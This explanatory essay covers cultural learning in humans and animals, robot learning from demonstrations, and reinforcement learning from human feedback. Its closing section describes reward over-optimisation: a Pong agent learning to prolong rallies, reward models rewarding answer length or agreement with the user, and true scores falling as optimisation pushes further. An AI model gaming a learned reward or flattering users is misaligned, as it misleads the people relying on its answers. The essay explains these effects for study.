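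Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in 1995 that copying does help the whole population if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. In the example, if starting from a copied technique reduces the points lost in working out the right one from 2 to 1, individual learners end up with 9 points, and so does everyone else. The gain comes from people who copy and then check or improve what they have copied.

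Copying can also work better than Rogers assumed, because people usually don't display everything they know. In 2010, Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and colleagues reported on a computer tournament in which 104 entrants proposed rules for learning in a changing world. In each round, a simulated individual could try something new, observe someone else or use something it already knew. Rules that relied heavily on observation did remarkably well, even when observing was no easier than experimenting. The winning rule learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to old information. The organisers argued that copying worked because individuals tended to perform the best action they knew, so anyone who copied them got information that had already been filtered. But the tournament rewarded rules for beating other rules, which a rule can do without making the population as a whole better off.

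### The collective brain

A larger population has more people who might think of an improvement. Henrich and the behavioural scientist Michael Muthukrishna use the term "collective brain" for a population whose members invent, copy and recombine ideas. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), they argue that the same person will appear more creative in a larger or better connected population because she has more ideas to combine. They note that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, as happened with calculus and the telephone. We would expect this if the ideas needed for each invention were already circulating.

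In 2004, Henrich published a model of how population size might affect skill. In each generation, N learners try to copy the previous generation's most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, and the most common result is lower by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. β measures how widely the results vary. A few learners do better than the person they copied, by luck or insight.

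Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Because of that tail, the average lies above the most common result, by 0.577β. The learners' average skill is therefore

best of the old generation − α + 0.577β.

In the same distribution, the best of N people is expected to exceed the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. We can therefore replace "best of the old generation" with the old average plus β ln N. Subtracting the old average gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

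change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill stays constant when this equals zero, which happens when ln N = α/β − 0.577. The break-even population is about 83 for a skill with α/β = 5 and about 616 for a harder skill with α/β = 7. A group of 500 would keep getting better at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7.

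Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argued that the islanders later lost bone tools and other complex techniques because too few people remained in contact to maintain them.

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the model's main prediction with a game in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male college students played 15 rounds in groups of two, four, eight or 16. They had seen how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net on a computer, and could learn from what others in their group had made. The larger groups were more likely to keep both techniques and to improve them.

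Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data from Derex and colleagues and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The disagreement is partly about whether to compare whole groups or their individual members. Suppose each player independently has a 10% chance of keeping the net technique. At least one person will then keep it in 19% of pairs but in 81% of groups of 16, even though nobody has learned anything from anyone. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) describes the objection that fewer large groups kept the net than one would expect if their members had behaved like members of small groups, and defends the original conclusions. A society that needs fishing nets benefits from having somebody who can still make one, even if the average member is no better at it.

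Another experiment from 2013, by Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, avoids this problem. Participants learned to edit an image or tie knots in a series of artificial generations. Every generation had the same number of learners, but some could learn from five people in the previous generation and others from only one. After ten generations, those who could learn from five people were much better at editing images. With the knots, both groups got worse over time, but the group that could learn from five people lost less skill.

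Having more people to copy doesn't always help. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) report that a larger population did not increase cumulative improvement in their own experiment. They had deliberately left out cues about whom to copy, and they suggest that any benefit from a larger population may depend on such factors. This is consistent with Henrich's formula, in which the term ln N appears only because everyone can identify the best person and copy her.

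Evidence from real societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. Other tests found a similar pattern on ten Pacific islands but none among 34 hunter-gatherer societies. Even where the pattern holds, better tools may have made the populations larger by helping to feed more people.

In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. One of their objections was that children in small societies learn many skills from their parents, not from the best expert in the whole population. If so, a larger population would add few useful people to learn from. Defenders of the link, including Henrich, reply that the relevant population is everyone who shares ideas, which can be much larger than one band. Kim Hill and colleagues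 estimated in 2014 that men in two hunter-gatherer societies, the Ache and the Hadza, see more than 300 other men making tools in their lifetimes, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. In Henrich's formula, 300 people could maintain skills with α/β up to about 6.3, but 20 people only up to about 3.6.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) answered in *Reply to Henrich et al* that their critics had misunderstood them. They said they objected to archaeologists using population size to explain patterns in the record, but had not dismissed population size altogether. The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The experiments make it plausible that larger groups help when learners can tell whom to copy, but a tool's disappearance from the archaeological record is not good evidence that a population shrank.

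People can also be too connected. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, was cheaper and had a longer range, and electric cars largely disappeared for a century. A solution that spreads everywhere early can stop people from developing one that starts out worse but would eventually be better. Partly separate groups have more time to develop different solutions before they compare them.

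### Understanding how things work

The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argued in 2020 that these theories put too much weight on social skills. They think technology accumulates mainly because humans are good at technical reasoning, the ability to work out what objects and materials can do. Someone who understands why a stick works as a lever can choose a better stick, or recognise a lever in a tool someone else has made. On this account, social skills help good techniques spread, but people need technical reasoning to understand and improve them.

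A 2009 experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen fits this view. Paper aeroplanes flew further over successive generations even when participants saw finished planes but never watched anyone fold one. They could apparently work out enough from the planes themselves. The children who solved the puzzle box alone and the toddlers who found a reward by its rattle also suggest that humans have an advantage in reasoning about objects.

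Derex and colleagues tested in 2019 whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it better. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each person saw some of the previous person's wheels and their speeds. Derex (2022) explains in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* that a wheel speeds up more easily when its weight is close to the centre, and that uneven weights can give it a better start. The wheels got faster over the generations, but participants' scores on a test of how the wheels worked did not improve. When participants could also pass on their theories, the theories were often incomplete and led the next person to explore only one of these two effects.

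Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021, but in their version, understanding increased along with speed. The two studies leave open how often people improve things they don't understand, though the maize and ash example shows that people can at least maintain such things.

The wheel is also a limited test because it has a best possible arrangement, which no one can improve on once it is found. Derex himself distinguishes between improving a tool within such limits and introducing a new physical effect that removes them. Chimpanzees, for example, sharpen sticks with their teeth to hunt small primates. However skilfully they bite, they crush and wet the fibres, which limits how sharp the point can get. Cutting the stick with a stone flake would avoid this, and heating it would harden the point. People may discover such an effect by accident, but making several work together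 in one tool usually takes time and deliberate changes to the parts. Technical reasoning probably matters more for this than for adjusting weights on a wheel.

### What other animals learn from each other

Many researchers long thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented alone. Two studies from 2024 challenge this. In one, Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that they could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then a red one. No bee solved it alone in up to 24 days. The researchers then trained some bees with an extra reward after the first step. Five of 15 untrained bees learned both steps from the trained bees without ever getting that extra reward.

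Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found something similar in chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the technique over the next three months.

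Humans provided the technique in both studies, so neither shows that animals accumulate one for themselves. An experiment with homing pigeons, described by Derex, comes closer to showing this. Pairs of pigeons flew home from the same place, and the researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one to simulate generations. The routes became more direct than those of pairs that stayed together, but a route can't improve beyond a straight line. The primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, thinks cumulative culture is at most extremely rare in other species but doubts that the puzzle-box experiment shows it is "totally absent in chimpanzees".

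In a 2024 paper, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that other animals also have cumulative culture, and that human culture is unique in being open-ended. Animal traditions improve for a while and then stop improving, while people keep finding new things to make and new goals to pursue. Morgan and Feldman attribute this partly to humans' ability to plan long sequences of actions with smaller goals inside larger ones. Someone making a bow, for example, has to find suitable wood, dry it and prepare a string before any of this is useful for hunting. On this account, humans differ from other animals in how they think about a task as well as in how well they copy one.

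### How much of the premise survives

There is good evidence that people owe most of what they can do to knowledge passed down by others. Nobody invents a language, a way to make cassava safe to eat and a canoe in one lifetime, and the dispute about population size does not affect this. The evidence is much weaker that a special set of social skills explains why humans are more capable than other animals. Humans are unusually good at learning from each other, but they also seem unusually good at reasoning about objects and planning ahead, and experiments have not cleanly separated these abilities.

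It may not be possible to say how much of human ability comes from learning from others and how much from individual reasoning, because each makes the other more useful. People who can't reason about wood and string will learn little from watching a bow-maker, but even a good reasoner who has never seen a bow will probably not invent one.

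## How do robots learn from human demonstrations?

Most people can fold a shirt, but hardly anyone could write down all the joint angles and grip forces it takes. Engineers therefore often show a robot what to do and train a policy on recordings of the demonstrations. The robot gets its skill from a person, as a child does when her father shows her how to open a jar. Depending on the method, the robot may learn the demonstrator's movements, the effects of those movements on objects, or the goal behind them.

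### Copying the demonstrator's actions

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. A person performs the task, usually by driving the robot by remote control. Many times a second, a computer records the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the person's command. Training then adjusts the policy's weights until it predicts the person's command from the images and joint positions. To run the policy, engineers feed it live images. The robot carries out the predicted command, takes a new picture and predicts the next command.

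This procedure does not account for the reason for an action. If the demonstrators always tap a box before opening it, the cloned policy will tap it too. The policy can also learn the wrong cue. In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues gave the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the light may learn to brake whenever the light is on. It will then fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

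Demonstrators do the same job in different ways. If half reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average movement will hit the cup. Many current systems avoid this with a diffusion policy, which learns the range of movements people made and picks one of them.

Sometimes a single image doesn't show a robot what to do next. *Towards Predictive, Aligned, and Scalable Robot Learning* (Astribot Team, 2026) gives the example of pouring water, where a transparent cup of water looks much the same before and after. The team, which works for a company that makes two-armed robots, gives its model, Lumo-2, a short record of the robot's own recent actions. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, announced a model with long-term and short-term memory for tasks that take more than ten minutes.

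### Why small errors add up

A more general weakness of behaviour cloning is that the robot's own mistakes take it into situations that the demonstrator never met. Suppose a policy learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane. If it makes a small error and drifts left, the road looks unlike anything in the recordings, so its next prediction is less reliable and the car may drift further. Dean Pomerleau met this problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, when he trained a small neural network to steer a van. He added images to the training data that were shifted to show the road from the wrong position, along with the steering needed to get back.

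In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how bad the problem can get. Let ε be the chance that the policy chooses a wrong action in the kind of situation the demonstrator met, and let T be the number of steps in the task. Each step that goes wrong costs 1. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the robot somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong as well. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a chance of at most ε each time, and it spoils at most T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

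ε × T × T = εT².

If the policy errs 1% of the time and the task has 100 steps, the formula gives 0.01 × 100² = 100, which allows for a mistake at every step. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.01 × 100 = 1.

The limit of 100 is loose because a mistake near the end affects only the few steps that remain. A robot that never recovers from a mistake has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, and it gets 37 steps wrong on average. If the policy errs 0.1% of the time, the average is about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of wrong steps, as the T² in the formula suggests.

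Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

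In the early rounds, the expert can share control with the policy. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes this as a mixture in which the expert has weight β and the policy has weight 1 − β. As β shrinks, more of the recordings come from situations the robot reaches by itself.

The new data includes the robot's mistakes and how to recover from them, which reduces the extra cost to the order of εT, or about 1 instead of up to 100 in the example. This works only if ε holds in the situations the robot reaches, where the right action may be harder to predict than in the situations the expert reaches. The expert must also be able to recover from a mistake within a few steps, so more labelling doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as dropping an egg.

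Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, and it did better than earlier methods in both. The expert was a person in the racing game Super Tux Kart and a planning program with near-perfect play in Super Mario Bros. A program can label any number of situations, but a person finds it hard to give the right steering angle for a still picture without feeling the car respond. Robot developers therefore often have an operator watch the robot and take over when it is about to fail, then train it on the operator's corrections.

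### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to infer the demonstrator's goal by searching for a scoring rule that would explain the behaviour it saw. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the robot is given the scoring rule and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. A robot that has worked out that the mug belongs on the plate can then find another route when something blocks the one it saw.

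This is difficult because many goals fit the same behaviour. If a woman moves a mug from the table to a high shelf, she may want the mug on the shelf, the table clear or the mug out of a toddler's reach. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that even a score of zero for everything is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Every method therefore needs some further assumption to choose among the candidates, such as a preference for scores that rate the demonstrated behaviour clearly above the alternatives.

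Demonstrations in different circumstances also help. If the shelf is full and the woman puts the mug on top of the fridge, she probably didn't care about the shelf. The infant lamp experiment used the same idea by varying whether the adult's hands were free.

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, applied the method to physical robots. Their system looks for a score r that solves

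maximise over r: (demonstrator's average score) − (best average score the robot can get).

One network learns to score the demonstrations higher than the robot's own attempts, while the robot practises to raise its score. As the robot improves, the network has to find subtler differences between the two. This training is often unstable and can take thousands of attempts. The University of Washington team reduced the number of attempts by having the robot also learn a model of what its actions do, so it could test plans there before moving.

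The robot learned to pick up an object and put it in place in under 40 minutes, without pretraining. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 12% for behaviour cloning from the same number of demonstrations, even though the cloning method also had the demonstrators' commands and the new system had only the observations. But the advantage depended on the task. Behaviour cloning succeeded 94% of the time at pushing a block, and on placing a mug on a plate the scores were 55% and 34%.

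These figures also come from the best version saved during training. The final version scored 68% on pick-and-place, 35% on the mug and only 62% on the block, so someone has to test the saved versions to find a good one. The demonstrations showed the robot itself under a person's control, so the system didn't have to translate from a human body to its own.

### Robots that follow instructions

A policy cloned from recordings of one task can usually do only that task. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are an attempt to build one policy for many tasks. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web to describe pictures and answer questions. They then train it on robot recordings to turn camera images and a written instruction into commands. The network learns from the recordings how to grasp a can and carry it to a basket, and it can learn from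 the web data which can holds a high-calorie drink. Astribot used an instruction that required this kind of knowledge in one of its tests.

Lumo-2 is a recent example. The Astribot Team started with Qwen3.5-4B, an existing vision-language model, and trained it on about 53 million examples of images, videos and text, many of them about locating objects and planning tasks. They also trained it on first-person videos of people and on recordings from Astribot's own robot and several other makes. Lumo-2 first predicts a compact summary of how the scene will change, then produces about one second of movement at a time, in 32 steps. Making fewer decisions reduces the effective value of T in the calculation above, but committing to longer stretches of movement makes a robot slower to react.

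The robot recordings come mostly from teleoperation, or remote control. The operator may wear a virtual-reality headset or move a pair of dummy arms, and the robot's arms follow hers. She figures out how to do the job with a gripper, so the recordings already contain commands that suit the robot's body. But each hour of data requires a working robot and at least an hour of somebody's time.

*Ropedia W0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public robot datasets for a model that predicts video, and got about 3,000 hours of usable robot footage. One operator working 40 hours a week would need about 75 weeks to record that much. The team also collected more than 10,000 hours of first-person human video, over 6,000 of them with its own cameras.

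Astribot tested Lumo-2 on 22 tasks, including ironing a shirt, making coffee and catching a rolling ball. It compared the model with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and with Fast-WAM, which learns to predict future images during training but skips that step when it runs. Each model had 20 trials per task, two from each of ten starting layouts, and the evaluations were blind. Lumo-2 did best in every category, and Fast-WAM never completed any part of the cocktail task. In a separate comparison, a version of Lumo-2 trained to predict changes in the scene had a success rate of 100% at collecting eggs from a conveyor belt and 82% at placing cubes on a rotating rack, compared with 92% and 74% for a version without that training.

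Astribot's scores don't show what Lumo-2 can do with an unfamiliar task, because the team had trained it further for the tested tasks. They also include partial credit for unfinished tasks. For four tasks, including making coffee and ironing, the testers started each part from a fresh, familiar position, which removes much of the compounding error that makes long tasks hard. A robot with a 90% chance of completing each of the six parts of ironing and hanging up a shirt would complete all six only 53% of the time.

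A better test of generalisation used 105 objects that were not in the training data. Lumo-2 again beat both rivals at picking them up and putting them where instructed. Astribot had trained the rivals on its pick-and-place recordings and gave Lumo-2 no extra training for the test, but Lumo-2 had already been trained on recordings of the same robot. Because Astribot prepared the rival models itself, someone else would have to repeat the comparison to show that the rivals were performing at their best.

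### The correspondence problem

People already film themselves cooking, cleaning and repairing things. A robot that could learn from these videos would have far more training data than one that depends on teleoperation. To learn from the videos, it has to work out which of its own actions correspond to those of a demonstrator with a different body. Researchers call this the correspondence problem.

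A person can turn a pen around between her fingers, but a robot with a two-jaw gripper may have to put it down and pick it up again. A child who watches her mother faces a milder version of this problem, because her hands are smaller and weaker than her mother's but have the same parts. A video of a person doesn't record the commands her brain sent to her muscles, or how hard she squeezed. When the camera is on her head, every object shifts in the picture as she looks around.

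The most direct approach is to convert human hand movements into robot movements. Astribot did this with recordings from an Apple Vision Pro headset, which tracks the wearer's hands. The team mapped the position of each wrist to the end of a robot arm and used the distance between thumb and index finger to decide how far to close the gripper. This method ignores the other three fingers. It works for picking up a can, but not for tasks in which the fingers do different things.

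Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeACT*, call the direct transfer of human motion "fundamentally ill-posed", because a robot with a different body may need different movements and contacts to do the same task. They argue that a robot should instead learn how a tool moves in relation to its target. When someone cuts an apple, the knife's movement relative to the apple matters more than the angle of her elbow. That relative movement also stays the same when her head and the camera move. Their system learned these relative movements from more than 3,000 videos of people, with no robot demonstrations. A separate program then chooses a grasp and moves the robot's arm so that the tool follows the predicted path.

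In a third approach, developers mix human videos into the training of a large VLA and treat people as one more type of robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested when this works. They trained models at Physical Intelligence on varying amounts of robot data, then trained each one further on a mixture of human and robot recordings. They then tested the models in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. In one test, the robot had to sort eggs by colour, a rule shown only in the human videos.

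The human videos helped most when the models had first trained on robot data covering many tasks, places and types of robot. As that variety increased, the network's internal activity for human and robot recordings became more alike, even though the researchers had added nothing to cause this. Physical Intelligence reports that, on tasks with little robot data, models trained with the human videos performed roughly twice as well as the same models without them. This is a substantial gain, but the company measured it on its own models, it depended on a large amount of earlier robot data, and a doubled success rate can still be low.

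Astribot found a similar effect with two kinds of human recordings. One came from the Vision Pro and included converted hand movements. The other showed people from three camera angles without any record of their movements, so Lumo-2 could learn from it only how scenes change. For each kind, Astribot compared a model trained on robot data alone with one trained for the same number of steps on a mixture of robot and human data. Adding human recordings substantially improved success with objects missing from the robot data, while performance on familiar objects held up. The gain from the second kind suggests that robots can learn something useful from ordinary video, without motion-tracking equipment. But the test covered only picking things up and putting them down, and the robot data already contained many examples of that.

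More human video seems to help. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) is a vision-language-action (VLA) model trained on over 20,000 hours of first-person video with labelled hand movements, and its developers credit scale for its successful transfer to robot hands. Liu and colleagues also found that adding human footage improved their model's predictions of what would happen in robot videos. In *Ego-Pi*, Kim, Wang and colleagues adapted π0.5 to robots with five-fingered hands, which reduces the mismatch between human and robot bodies.

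Some evidence comes from outside the companies and teams that designed these methods. In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) added a limited number of human demonstrations to a small robot dataset. This nearly doubled performance in environments the robot had not trained in, but slightly reduced it in familiar ones. They work for Scale, which sells training data and so benefits if human recordings prove useful. The gain was similar in size to the one Physical Intelligence found, but it required little robot data, which suggests that a huge robot dataset is not always necessary.

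*Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models*, an August 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and colleagues, still lists the mismatch between human and robot bodies among the central challenges, along with whether a robot can physically carry out what it has learned.

### Learning a skill from one video

The most ambitious systems try to learn a task by watching a person do it, as a child does when she sees someone open a box and then opens it herself. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer via Co-Constructed Shared Latent Dynamics* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that watches one video of a person doing a task and then attempts it, without being given a remote-control demonstration of that task.

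The system first learns from 1,119 pairs of recordings, each with a person and a robot doing the same thing at their own pace. It describes actions by what they do to objects. If a person pushes a cup five centimetres with her knuckles and a robot does it with the side of its gripper, the model should predict the same cup movement for both. Li and colleagues also require different predictions for actions with different effects, because a model could otherwise ignore actions and always predict the same result. In simulation, the system succeeded 64% of the time with both requirements and 39% with neither.

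When the robot sees a new video, it first estimates how far it has got through the task compared with the person. It then searches for movements that should change the objects in the same way, and favours movements similar to those that robots have made before. After each step it looks again and makes a new plan, so it can go at its own speed and adjust when something moves unexpectedly.

Li and colleagues tested the system on two physical robots, a humanoid and an arm fixed to a table. Each robot attempted each of five tabletop tasks 15 times. The table shows the number of successes in 75 attempts.

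| Method | Humanoid | Table-mounted arm |
|---|---|---|
| Converting hand movements directly | 7 (9%) | 5 (7%) |
| UniSkill, an earlier method for learning from human video | 26 (35%) | 23 (31%) |
| Same planner, without the training that links human and robot actions | 28 (37%) | 25 (33%) |
| Co-World Model | 50 (67%) | 46 (61%) |

The very low scores in the top row show how little a robot gains from copying a person's movements when its body is different. Another comparison, done only in simulation, concerns the difference between copying a result and copying how someone reached it. The success rate fell from 64% to 25% when the same planner was guided only by the final arrangement of the objects, so the robot benefited from seeing the intermediate stages. But this is still emulation, repeated many times within one task, because at each stage the robot copied the changes in the objects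 and not the person's movements.

The developers ran these tests themselves and reported them in a manuscript that was still under review. The 75 attempts per robot are enough to show a clear advantage over the other methods in this set-up, but the 15 attempts per task are too few to estimate success on a single task precisely. Inserting one object into another worked 7 times out of 15 on each robot, so the true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 25% to 70%. Slips and missed contacts caused the most failures, 14 of 54. The robots could not sense force, and video can't provide that information. In a second simulator, the system succeeded in 81% of attempts to pick up and place objects but only 10% of attempts to plug in a charger, which requires millimetre precision.

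The robot also relied on much more than the single video. Besides the 1,119 pairs, the system used a previously trained image-recognition network. The pairs covered moving, placing and rearranging objects, and three of the five physical tasks were of those kinds. So the robot mostly used the new video to learn which objects to move and where, and much of its skill came from earlier data. Even with only a quarter of the robot recordings, along with all of the human ones, the system succeeded 57% of the time in simulation.

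Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, also reduced the need for matched human and robot recordings, by pairing videos of different people doing the same task in different places. They gave the model one person's video and a single image of the second scene, and it had to predict the other person's movements. Since the two places might look quite different, copying the appearance of the first video didn't help, and the model had to pick out what the two people did in common.

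After this pretraining, the researchers trained the model on robot data and gave it a human video as a guide to each task. On MimicDroid, a simulated benchmark, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 41% for the same base model without the paired human videos. With a stronger base model, the paired videos raised the success rate from 60% to 78%. The improvement was largest on the levels with the least familiar situations, so the model is unlikely to have just memorised its training tasks. It still needed robot demonstrations to learn to control the robot.

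Systems also differ in what they count as one demonstration. After the 20,000 hours of pretraining, NVIDIA's researchers taught robots new tasks with human recordings and a single demonstration on the robot. Li's robot had no demonstration on its own body for the new task, but it had already learned from the paired recordings. Han and Nemekhbold's robot had no pretraining, but it saw several demonstrations and practised for up to 40 minutes. None of these robots could learn a new skill from one human video without either extensive earlier data or practice.

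## What do machines learn from human feedback?

Demonstrations help only with what a person can show. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a robot with a single leg, but almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one. The same is true of much written work, since a reader who couldn't write a good summary of a long report may still recognise the better of two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains machines on judgements of this kind. It has three steps:

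1. The machine produces two or more outputs for the same task, and a person says which is better.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives every output a number, called a reward.
3. They train the machine by reinforcement learning to produce outputs with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The reward model saves human labour, because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice and no person could judge all of it.

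### From backflips to chatbots

Much of the current method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. After the researchers themselves made about 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, a one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. On eight standard robot tasks, where contractors did most of the judging, 700 comparisons per task worked nearly as well as giving the robot the true score. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reported a double backflip from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that could consider a whole series of movements and so count the rotations.

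OpenAI used the method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for the model to copy and then ranked the answers it produced. The contractors preferred the answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

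Some of that improvement came from the answers the contractors had written, but the rankings also helped. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model that had learned only from the written answers 73% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### Turning choices into scores

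Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than marks on a scale. To get from comparisons to rewards, developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

This is the logistic function, and the assumption is called the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

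Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made. If the model gave A a 73% chance and the person chose B, the adjustment is larger than if the person had chosen A.

Only the differences between rewards count, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The rewards therefore indicate only whether one answer is better than another, not whether either is good. A rater's choice between two dreadful answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones.

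### Training towards a high score

In the last step, developers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy).

The distance is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one divides the new probability of each output by its old probability, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over the outputs the new policy produces. The number β sets how much the distance costs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a derivation of the best possible policy, which has a simple form:

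new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose a model has two equally likely answers to a question, with rewards of 2 and 1. If β = 1, training weights their probabilities by e² and e¹, so the better answer becomes e times as likely as the other, with a probability of 73%. If β = 0.2, it becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, with a probability of 99.3%.

The best policy with β = 1 still gives the worse answer 27% of the time, because the distance is subtracted from the reward. Always giving the better answer would earn a reward of 2, but subtracting the distance of ln 2 = 0.69 leaves 1.31. The 73% policy earns only 1.73 on average, but subtracting its distance of 0.11 leaves 1.62.

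Errors in the reward model matter much more when β is small, and can then determine which answer the model gives. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the error multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.6 at β = 1 but by 12 at β = 0.2.

The formula also works backwards, so one can use the old and new probabilities of two answers to calculate the difference between their rewards, and therefore predict which answer people will prefer. Direct preference optimisation uses this to train a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Most of the problems below affect both methods.

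### How much a comparison tells the machine

The answer to "which is better?" carries at most one bit of information. The 900 comparisons used to teach the backflip therefore come to about 113 bytes, roughly one text message, or slightly more because the judges could also call a tie. If contractors ranked four answers to each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data, each ranking had 24 possible orders, and all the rankings together carried at most 19 kilobytes.

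So little information can have such a large effect because the machine learns most of what it needs in other ways. The robot learned to jump and turn by practising, and the judges only steered it towards attempts that looked more like a backflip. A language model draws on its pretraining. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, even though both were very rare in its feedback data. The contractors' rankings probably made it more likely to use what it already knew in the way a user wanted, rather than teaching it French or programming.

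A comparison also doesn't record why the rater made the choice. Suppose a rater sees two answers about a small child's fever and prefers the one that is correct, calm and longer. Any of these qualities might have decided the choice. Many comparisons can show which quality mattered, but only if correct answers are sometimes short or alarming. If the better answers are usually longer, a reward model can predict people's choices quite well by measuring length.

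*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can solve this problem, because a single choice can never capture everything a rater values about an answer. What it does capture includes superficial features, such as whether the answer agrees with the user. The paper argues for this claim but does not test it experimentally, and the evidence on flattery below suggests that the claim goes too far.

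### Over-optimisation

The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and training pushes the machine toward outputs that score highly on it. Up to a point, these are also outputs that people like. Beyond that point, the machine may improve its score in ways that people dislike or don't care about.

Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Asking for new comparisons throughout training prevented this, because people could judge what the program was now doing. Researchers using DAgger apply the same idea when they ask an expert about situations the robot has reached by itself.

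To measure the effect in language models, one would need human judgements of an enormous number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Its scores counted as the truth, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then picked the best of n answers according to a smaller model and looked up the true score. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell. It followed

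true score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/2b. At twice that distance, all the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, then checked that it held up to 60,000, so it is more than a curve drawn through known points. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula.

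Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

Making the problem much smaller by collecting more comparisons would take a very large number of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and stopped each time when the true score was highest. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M). Ignoring constants, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

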